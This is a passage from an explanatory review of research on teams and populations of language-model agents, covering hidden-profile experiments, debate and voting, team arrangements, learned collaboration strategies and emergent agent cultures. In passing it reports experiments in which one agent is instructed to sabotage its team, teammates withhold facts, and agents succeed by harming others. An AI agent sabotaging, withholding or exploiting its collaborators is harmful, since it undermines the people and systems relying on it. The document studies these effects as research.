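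Language models fail in a similar way. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of agents from 15 models on 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents had to choose where to evacuate people. They all knew that West City had hotels and supplies, but only one knew that a dam upstream was about to release water towards its bridge. After discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks, and they scored 38.5% in groups and 60.4% with all the facts.

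Whether these groups failed depends on the baseline. Before discussion, agents with partial information were right only 8 to 22% of the time, depending on the model, so talking helped most of them. In Steiner's terms, the discussion was a gain over what the members would have chosen alone but a large loss compared with what they collectively knew. *Process gains in group decision making* uses the more lenient baseline, measuring a group's potential by its members' decisions before they talk.

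The agents could use the facts once they had them. Li and colleagues tried several kinds of discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Kind of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share a few facts and argue against the favorite before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

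Instructing agents to share everything worked less well, raising GPT-4.1's score to only 46.7% in a separate test on three tasks. Telling one agent in four to disagree with the others roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score on those tasks, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Larger groups gained less from discussion, although the researchers used different tasks for each group size, and only a few tasks for most sizes.

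Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, mention information overload and biased memory among the reasons people miss hidden profiles. Overload is less likely to explain why agents miss them, because the agents have a dozen short facts in front of them throughout the discussion. Li and colleagues think the agents don't consider what the others might know but haven't yet said.

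Anthropic ran a similar test with groups of four Claude agents choosing between two options, 400 times for each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose it 17 to 36% of the time, less often than chance, because the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Even the best groups did worse than a single agent given all the facts, which was right nearly 100% of the time.

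One agent can't always be given all the facts, since they may be confidential or too numerous for it to read. Both tests use problems designed to mislead anyone with partial information, and neither measures how common such problems are in ordinary work. When the shared facts already point to the right answer, a group can leave many other facts out of its discussion and still choose correctly.

### Are some groups more intelligent in general?

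People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general intelligence factor. In 2010, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the smartest member. Groups scored higher on it when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared speaking turns more equally.

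Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data in 2017 and found little support for a general factor of collective intelligence. That same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies in which the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups and equal turn-taking made no difference.

Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered in 2021 with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skills did. They had much more data than the critics, which makes the factor harder to dismiss. But the evidence is mostly correlational, so good collaboration might partly be a result of having capable members. A general factor also doesn't imply strong synergy, because some groups could be consistently better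 than others even if every group did worse than its best member.

It is also unclear how much individual ability matters in groups of language models. Li and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when given all the facts didn't reliably predict how well groups of that model did. GPT-5 models reasoned well alone but did much worse in groups than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, by contrast, found that groups of more capable Claude models did better. These findings could both be true, since Anthropic compared models from a single developer, which probably differ less in how they approach a discussion. But both studies used only hidden profiles, and finding a general factor would require giving the same groups many different kinds of task.

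## When do teams of language models beat a single model?

How well a team does on tasks other than pooling scattered facts depends partly on how it is organised. In an independent team, members work separately until the end. In a centralised team, they take subtasks from an orchestrator, and in a decentralised team, they message one another until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another.

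### Debate

Debate is the best-known decentralised arrangement. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a version in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote determines the final answer.

Later studies suggest that teams gain more from voting than from debate. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Choi and colleagues found on seven benchmarks that voting on the agents' first answers, before any debate, accounted for most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that debate did not reliably beat a single agent that reasoned step by step, or one that answered several times and kept its most common answer (self-consistency).

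Debate can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. On one chemistry question, GPT-4.1 was right and its two teammates were wrong, but after the debate all three agreed on a wrong answer.

### Which tasks gain from a team?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared all four kinds of team with a single agent. This is the published version of the study whose definition of a multi-agent system appeared earlier. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts, tools and total budget the same while they changed the arrangement. With six benchmarks, this came to 260 combinations. The average share of tasks completed was:

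| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and arrangements, teams did about as well as single agents, but they scored 28 points higher on financial analysis and 40 points lower on planning.

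The difference depends largely on whether the work splits into parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and ran short of steps. To make a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralised teams assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then spent part of a fixed budget telling one another what they had found. A developer who paid for more steps might see a smaller loss.

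### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would tell a developer when to use a team. They fitted a statistical model to all 260 results. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents in this model is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is positive when P is low and reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. Above that, the model predicts that more agents will do harm. This makes sense, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves a team ten points to gain and ninety to lose.

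On the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. But the true threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second coefficient is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

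The results include exceptions to the threshold. Decentralised teams raised the score on office tasks from 62.9% to 66.4%, although the single agent was already well above the threshold. Planning and software repair had similar baselines, yet the best teams lost 22 points on planning and only one on software repair. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing, not a universal principle. For a new kind of task, asking whether the work can be divided is probably more useful.

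### How mistakes spread

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work followed from failures of coordination, not ratios of failure rates. In the study's summary figures, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

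An orchestrator catches some mistakes. Agents left out a fact established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But more communication can also create mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, which had the most complicated rules.

The independent teams were unusually handicapped because their last step joined the members' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against voting.

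### Splitting the difference with an expert

A team that discusses a problem openly can do worse than its best member, even when it knows who that member is. Pappu and colleagues asked four agents to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and gave one agent the US Coast Guard's reasoning about each item. The agents stated their views, talked for four rounds and settled on a ranking. The team's ranking was worse than the one the expert produced alone, even when the instructions named the expert and urged the others to defer. Naming the expert helped only modestly, so identifying the expert was not the main difficulty.

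In the transcripts, the agents look for a compromise. If the expert ranks an item first and the others rank it fifth, sixth and eighth, averaging the four ranks puts it fifth. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones because the expert's view counted for less. Human groups in comparable experiments usually match their expert once they know who the expert is.

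On five AI benchmarks, teams fell 6.3 to 41.1% short of a perfect router. As with the GPQA questions described earlier, this comparison exaggerates the gap between a team and its best single member. Even so, the GPQA team achieved only weak synergy without help. Compromising did have one benefit, which is that the results barely suffered when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team.

### Teams that learn how to work together

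The teams in that study had no roles or procedures. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues asked whether a team could work out useful ones from experience. Their mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The team learned a set of written strategies, while the models' weights stayed fixed. Each strategy specifies which models take part in each phase of a discussion, in what roles and for how many rounds, and whether the others receive a summary.

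The learning used 15 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest called AIME:

1. The team tries a problem with a simple strategy of separate answers, two rounds of debate and a vote.
2. The model o3-mini reads the transcript and the result, and proposes up to three changes to the strategy. The team tries each one. This repeats for six rounds.
3. The team tests any strategy that solves the problem on five other training problems. A separate copy of o3-mini rejects strategies that contain answers or facts about a particular problem.
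4. The researchers keep up to ten strategies that together solve as many training problems as possible, and make no further changes.

For each new problem, the team runs every strategy to produce a pool of written solutions. Then o3-mini reads them all, looks for faulty steps and picks one.

Some of the strategies suit the strengths and weaknesses of particular models. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes found cases the other models missed, but it also made more mistakes. In one strategy, it therefore gives its reasoning, and the other two models then recheck the disputed steps without DeepSeek-V3.

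| Method | Average on five mathematics and physics tests |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote of the three models | 47.3% |
| Best member alone | 48.8% |
| Debate | 52.7% |
| Best member with self-consistency, ten answers | 55.4% |
| Three copies of o3-mini with the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| Mixture of Agents (models write answers, another combines them) | 57.3% |
| One o3-mini playing every role, with about the team's computation | 58.7% |
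| Perfect router over the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team with learned strategies | 66.7% |

The team beat its best member by 17.9 points and a single agent with similar resources by 8 points. It also beat a perfect router, which would always send a problem to a member that could solve it, so the team must have solved some problems that every member got wrong alone. On one contest problem, o3-mini found the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction. The team answered 3840, which no member had given at first.

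This is among the best evidence of strong synergy in language models, but the router is an easier baseline to beat than it appears. It chose from one answer per member, while the team could choose from up to ten solutions. The members might have solved some of the problems that all three failed if they had made a few more separate attempts. The comparison with a single agent is fairer, and its results vary. The team led by 17.5 points on the 2025 AIME contest but by only 2.7 on the 2026 contest, which is less than one problem out of 30. On HMMT, a harder contest, the team and the single agent tied at 39.4%.

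The strategies alone don't explain the gain either, since three copies of o3-mini using them did worse than one o3-mini playing all the parts. The mixture of models evidently mattered. But the strategies had been learned with the mixed group, so they may not have suited three identical models.

### Recognising the right answer

A second team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 learned strategies for questions about knowledge and logic. It averaged 72.8%, compared with 65.9% for its best member. A single agent playing all the roles scored 72.1%, and a perfect router would have scored 79.6%.

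This team's pool of solutions contained a correct one for 87.9% of the questions, well above the router's score, but the model acting as judge often picked a wrong one. When the pool contained a correct solution, the judge picked one about 83% of the time, compared with 89% for the mathematics team.

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues measured how recognisable right answers were on each of their eight tests. They showed ten other models a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and counted how often the models chose the correct one. They then ranked the tests by this measure and by how much the team had gained over its best member. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order.

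The likely reason is that a correct step helps a team only if the other agents can see that it is correct. An agent can point out a flaw in a proof, but one that remembers an obscure fact may have no way to convince another that remembers it differently. However, the evidence comes from only eight tests, and the researchers did not test whether making correct answers easier to recognise would improve the team's results.

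### Is a team worth the money?

Current models do much better alone than the ones in these studies, which leaves less for a team to add. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues used older models because newer ones solve nearly everything on several of the tests. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two recent models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on building 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as the leader of up to five sub-agents at a time. The score is the share of tests that the finished application passed.

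| Model and reasoning effort | Alone: score | Alone: cost per app | Team: score | Team: cost per app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 93.2% | $122 |

Only the first team's gain was statistically significant. Much of the extra cost came from sub-agents rereading the specification and their own notes each time they called the model. Teams were also sometimes slower. At maximum effort, Opus took 75 minutes alone and 174 with a team, because it ran builders and testers in successive rounds.

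Raising GPT 6 Sol's reasoning effort improved its score more than adding a team did, although it also cost more. Claude Opus 5.5, working alone at medium effort, scored higher than every GPT 6 Sol arrangement and cost less than half as much as the most expensive one. Vals AI ran each arrangement only once and on one kind of work, so the smaller differences could easily change.

### Ideas without a right answer

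A team looking for new ideas doesn't have to agree on anything. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compared 4,541 ideas from teams of language models with 341 from human teams on six problems. The models' ideas were 1.5 standard deviations more creative on average. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the average idea from the models would beat about 93% of the human ones. The advantage came from novelty, as the models' ideas and the human ones were about equally useful.

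The teams of models also outperformed single agents. But the large figure of 1.5 applies only to the comparison with people, so it doesn't measure how much the models gained from working together. Conversations that covered many themes led to more creative ideas in both human and model teams, which fits the view that variety helps most when a group is searching.

### Why the studies disagree

The self-organising team's results seem to contradict the 45% threshold. On the 2024 contest problems held back for testing, o3-mini scored 64.4% alone, which is above the threshold, so using a team should have lowered the score. Instead, the team scored 84.7%, while a single agent given the same amount of computation scored 74.0%.

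The kind of task probably explains much of this. Each member of the mathematics team was given the whole problem, and a failed attempt did no damage because the judge could ignore it. In Minecraft or a software project, an agent's mistake changes the world its teammates work in. Messages between agents also leave out details that a single agent would still have in its history.

The teams also differed in their members. Most of Kim and colleagues' teams ran on one model. When they tried 13 mixed teams on web research, the centralised ones scored 12.6 points below teams built only on the strong model, and the decentralised ones gained just 2 points. Some of the teams that fell short of their experts were also mixed, so variety alone is not enough. The same learned strategies also added little when every member was a copy of o3-mini. The most successful team had both different members and a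 procedure that took account of their strengths. No study has yet varied the task, budget, mix of models and procedure together, so we can't say how much each contributes.

Another possible explanation is that models are not very good teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including several released in the second half of 2026, on 240 tasks, and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. Every model passed most tasks with a well-behaved teammate, but its score dropped by 20 to 47 points when a teammate caused a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pressing for a bad deal. In negotiations, the leading models asked what the other side needed in 99% of runs and then accepted its weaker offer in 81%. This looks much like the compromising that diluted the experts' views.

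Coding agents have similar trouble. The best ones lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work, according to Diyi Yang, senior author of a study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. It is less clear whether greater capability alone will fix this. In Wu and colleagues' tests, general capability predicted much of a model's score as a teammate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports no such link among eight models, even though they were told to help and lost nothing by doing so. That experiment tested willingness to help, whereas Wu and colleagues' tests also required a model to notice that something was wrong, which may depend more on general ability.

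### Can one model do the group's work internally?

In mathematics, a single o3-mini playing every role in the learned strategies achieved more than half of the team's gain over its best member. For the other team, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved about 90% of the gain. Some of this improvement came from the extra computation, but the results suggest that a model can get much of the benefit of a discussion without a partner.

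*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained to reason at length already do this. Evans and colleagues cited the study as evidence for a social explosion of intelligence. Kim, Lai and colleagues collected written reasoning on 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from similar models without such training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four conversational behaviors: asking and answering a question, shifting to a different perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

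DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included questions and answers 35 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V3's, and shifts of perspective 21 points more often, after accounting for its greater length. These behaviors were more common on harder problems.

These counts don't show that the conversation helps, so the researchers tried changing the conversation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns, called features, that researchers can often interpret. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature that activates on words such as "Oh!", when a speaker expresses surprise or realises something. They then steered the model by adding this feature to its activity as it wrote each token.

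The test was Countdown, a number puzzle in which a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviors more common, along with checking results and backtracking from failed attempts.

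The researchers also strengthened randomly chosen features, because any disturbance might have made the model try more options. Random conversational features improved accuracy by about 4 points more than other random features, and the surprise feature improved it far more than either. Conversational features in general therefore seem to help a little, while most of the effect comes from the surprise feature.

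In another experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Countdown by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and argue with itself more, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Other copies first learned to imitate either dialogues or monologues that reached correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copy trained on dialogues scored 38% and the one trained on monologues scored 28%. The model that had started without dialogues eventually caught up. With a Llama model of the same size, the gap widened instead, to 40% for dialogues against 18% for monologues after 150 steps.

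### Is it really a society?

The experiments are good evidence that a habit of questioning and doubting improves reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the model contains several distinct thinkers. A person working on a puzzle alone may also mutter "oh, wait" and try something else. The steered model checked its results more often, so a simpler explanation is that the feature prompts it to notice errors.

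Kim, Lai and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify separate voices in the reasoning, each with its own personality and expertise. They tested this method on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, where it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. Because those transcripts did have several speakers, the test doesn't show whether the method would also find several voices in the writing of one person who keeps changing their mind.

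The supposed voices also lack the differences between members that make a group useful in theory. They share one set of weights and can all read everything written so far, so none has private information and they are likely to have the same blind spots. By the definition used earlier, a model that reasons in a single sequence is one agent, even if it argues with itself. Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one. "Society" is better understood as a description of the reasoning's style than as a finding about how the model works.

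### Training the group's answers into one model

A model can also learn from what a group has produced. In Zhuang, Wang and Sun's *AGORA* (2025), several small models write mathematics problems and solve them. The other models check each solution, which counts as correct only if they all approve. The models then train on the best approved solutions, regardless of which model wrote them.

On four tests, this raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 37.0 to 55.9, while the best method that didn't use its peers reached 49.4. Some of the gain is ordinary learning from a better teacher, since the group included a larger model, Gemma3-4B, that started at 51.8. But Qwen3-1.7B finished above the starting score of the strongest model in the group.

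The unanimous check has the same weakness as a majority vote. If all the models approve the same faulty argument, they will then train on it. Zhuang and colleagues reduce this risk by periodically testing the group on outside problems with known answers.

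## Do populations of AI agents build up a culture?

Models that train on one another's approved solutions are passing on knowledge, which is the beginning of a culture. Cumulative culture also requires them to keep that knowledge and improve it beyond what any one model could reach alone. A population of agents might pass on knowledge without accumulating it in this way. For example, if a million agents learned to greet each other in the same way, they would share a custom that didn't make any of them more capable.

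Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, turn this into a test. Suppose that G generations of agents each learn for a time T, and that each generation can watch the one before it. Culture has accumulated if

R(generation G, after T) > R(lone agent, after G × T)

where R is the score on the task. With five generations that play 100 games each, the fifth must beat an agent that has played 500 games alone. This is a compute-matched comparison spread over time, and few studies of artificial cultures include one.

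### Learning by watching

A population can't accumulate anything until its members can learn from each other. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents that imitate others in a simulated 3D world. The agents had to visit several identical goals in the right order, which they could discover by trial and error or by following somebody who knew it. According to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), they could learn from a single demonstration by a person, although their training had included no human data. Their weights didn't change during a test, so they kept what they learned only in their memory of that episode. This was one step of transmission from an expert to a learner, and the learner didn't have to improve on the expert.

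Cook and colleagues added successive generations of agents. Their tasks included predicting a long sequence of digits, visiting goals in a hidden order on a small grid, and finding a short route through cities when the agents could see only some of the cities' positions. The agents first trained alongside an "oracle", a program that knew the solution but made deliberate mistakes. The chance of seeing the oracle fell from 100% in the first trial to zero in the last, so the agents learned to copy it and then to manage alone. In the tests, the best agent of the previous generation took the oracle's place.

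On the first two tasks, later generations outperformed a lone agent with the same total experience. On the third, the lone agent with the long lifetime failed to learn, so later generations were compared only with one trained on shorter lifetimes. On the digit task, agents that trained with a very accurate oracle accumulated less, probably because they relied on copying and explored too little. Agents that trained with a nearly random oracle never learned to copy well.

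In a second version, each generation started from random weights and trained while its predecessor acted nearby. After one round on the digit task, the agents outperformed a lone agent that had trained for as long as five generations. The lone agent had settled too early on what it learned first. Resetting part of a lone agent's network also helped, and combining resets with generations helped most. The advantage of generations therefore comes partly from starting afresh and partly from learning from predecessors.

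In both versions, a program picked the best member of each generation for the next to learn from, so the agents didn't have to work out whom to copy. The time T counts only one agent's experience, even though the members of a generation practised in parallel.

### A library of checked solutions

Language models can pass on knowledge as text. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a population of four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. As in AGORA, the models solve mathematics problems separately and train only on solutions that all their peers approve. The system adjusts the problems' difficulty to what the models can solve. The models rank the approved solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Training starts once 1,024 have accumulated.

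| Model | Before | Best method without peers | After POLIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

The scores are averages over four tests of mathematics and science, and the gains range from 8.8 to 18.9 points. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B are identical to those for AGORA, which Zhuang also worked on, so the two papers appear to describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Gemma3-4B's result is the most informative because that model was the strongest member from the start and had no better model to learn from, but it still finished 5 points above the best solitary method.

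Zhuang then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Average score of the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without ranking by quality | 47.8 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Models before the experiment | 41.5 |
| Without peer checking | 37.8 |

Removing peer checking did the most harm, lowering performance by 17 points and leaving the models worse than when they started, because they then trained on one another's mistakes. Without the training step, the models kept only 4 of the 13 points they had gained, so most of the accumulated knowledge was in their weights and not in the library.

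POLIS meets part of the definition of cumulative culture, because its models passed on solutions, kept the good ones and improved over successive rounds. But the improvement accumulates only through training. Each stored item solves a separate problem, and no model extends another's solution the way Greenlandic hunters reshaped a bad rudder into a keel.

Checking also takes computation that a lone model could use for more attempts, and Zhuang leaves comparisons under a fixed compute budget to later research. Some gains are also small in absolute terms. BitCPM4-1B's 63% improvement on the AIME mathematics contest was a rise from 3.0% to 4.9%, or less than one problem out of 30.

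### Notes that outlive their authors

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can build directly on each other's work. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food to stay alive. Each lives for at most 100 time steps and can use energy to produce offspring. Agents can also leave written notes on the grid, which others can read, edit, carry away or destroy. All the agents run on one model with fixed weights, so a discovery outlasts the agent that made it only if that agent tells another or writes it down.

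The researchers ran each version of this world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. They didn't give the agents a common task. In the main version, food was scarce and the prompt only encouraged agents to understand their surroundings.

| Version | Average survival of the population, in steps | Notes per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Prompt gives only the rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
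| Prompt urges creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can't read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Populations collapsed fastest when the prompt urged creativity, because agents wrote notes and neglected to find food or reproduce. Populations with plentiful food also collapsed, and their agents fought over territory more often. The researchers suspect that a longer history gave the model too much to process and made its decisions less stable.

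To find out whether notes built on earlier ones, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which existing notes had influenced each new one. The main version produced the deepest lineages, and the longest chain in each run averaged 175 notes. When agents couldn't read notes, the chains stayed short. In one lineage, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food.

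When food was plentiful, the longest chain averaged 102 notes, which the researchers take as a sign that these agents seldom built on earlier work. But these populations survived only a quarter as long as those in the main version, so their chains grew faster per step. The difference in chain length may mostly reflect how long each population survived.

It is also doubtful that the notes made the agents more capable. The populations that couldn't read them survived longest. The researchers attribute this to the lighter load on each agent. Even so, these agents apparently did better without their inherited knowledge, whereas Arctic peoples depended on theirs to stay alive. Most notes repeated something already written. In the main version of the experiment, only about one in 250 scored above 3 on a novelty scale from 0 to 5. *TerraLingua* is good evidence that agents can keep and elaborate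 a body of text over many generations, but the text doesn't necessarily hold more useful knowledge as it grows.

### How conventions form

Populations can also develop shared habits without writing anything down. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 language-model agents played a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five games and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

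The choice of letter wasn't random, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third game, they picked it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The imbalance then grew because every agent that switched to M made M a safer choice for its next partner. A developer who tested agents individually before their first game would have missed this bias.

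Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched to that letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

A population that agrees on M is no better off than one that agrees on Q, so these conventions are culture without improvement. They may still make later accumulation easier. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, studied small neural networks that had no human language to start from. A speaker used one of 100 symbols to refer to an object in a scene, and a listener had to pick the object out. Both then adjusted their weights, and the listener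 also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. After two million games among ten agents on one set of images, the results were:

| Version | Correct picks | Chance that two agents use the same symbol for a scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full version | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| Listeners don't imitate | 99.1% | 53.8% |
| Half the agents only speak and half only listen | 97.9% | 1.6% |

The last row shows that agents can understand each other very well without a common language, because each listener learned every speaker's private language. Agents converged on a common language when they had to both speak and listen, because understanding a symbol gave them a reason to use it themselves. Agreement stayed at about 92% in populations of 1,000.

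A common language helped newcomers most. In a separate experiment, a new agent needed about 10,000 games on average to learn the language of a population that had not used imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had been strong. In terms of the model linking population size to skill in humans, conventions make copying easier, which should help a population keep the skills it has.

### Drift and the loss of variety

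Knowledge can change as agents pass it on, even if none of them intends it to. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes chains in which each agent receives a text, rewrites it and hands it to the next. Properties of the texts such as toxicity, positivity and length drifted towards certain levels, which the researchers call attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and it also depended on the model and the instructions.

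A simple calculation shows why a test of one retelling could miss this. Suppose each agent moves a text a fraction c of the way from its current level towards an attractor a. If the text starts at x₀, its level after n retellings is

xₙ = a + (1 − c)ⁿ(x₀ − a)

If c is 0.1, each retelling removes 10% of the text's remaining distance from the attractor, so 21% of the original distance is left after 15 retellings. Agents can avoid this drift by copying a file exactly instead of rewriting it, but they will also copy its errors.

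Models that train on model output lose unusual examples, a related problem called model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the output later narrows overall. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses an unusual method, and the next model trains on 1,000 texts drawn at random from the last model's output. The chance that none contains the method is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model never learns the method, it can't pass it on. Common settings that make a model favor its most likely words remove rare material even faster, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.

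How serious this is depends on what happens to the older data. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), loss of variety is mathematically inevitable for models of any size if synthetic text completely replaces real text in every generation. But developers have little reason to throw away everything people have written, and *Context Collapse* cites work suggesting that many catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that real data has a stabilising effect, and cites evidence that adding synthetic data to the old data works better than replacing the old data, and that checking synthetic data before reuse helps.

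POLIS is consistent with this, since its models got worse when they trained on unchecked solutions. But checking solves only part of the problem. Zhuang warns that training every member on the same library may make the models more alike. The mixed population had learned faster than populations whose members were all of similar size, so a culture that spreads its best solutions efficiently may lose the variety that produced them.

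### When agents copy the successful

In the human model, skill improves because learners copy the most successful person. Among AI agents, copying the most successful one can leave the population worse off if that agent succeeded by harming others.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which they could give up resources to benefit others. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the models may have tended to rewrite strategies in a particular direction whichever agents survived, a possibility the design could not rule out.

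Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, taking either a collective or a selfish attitude, and then to turn each strategy into code. The resulting 9,216 programs could play many games without further calls to a model.

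In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which doubles in value and is then shared equally. If n players take part and n_c of them contribute, a player earns

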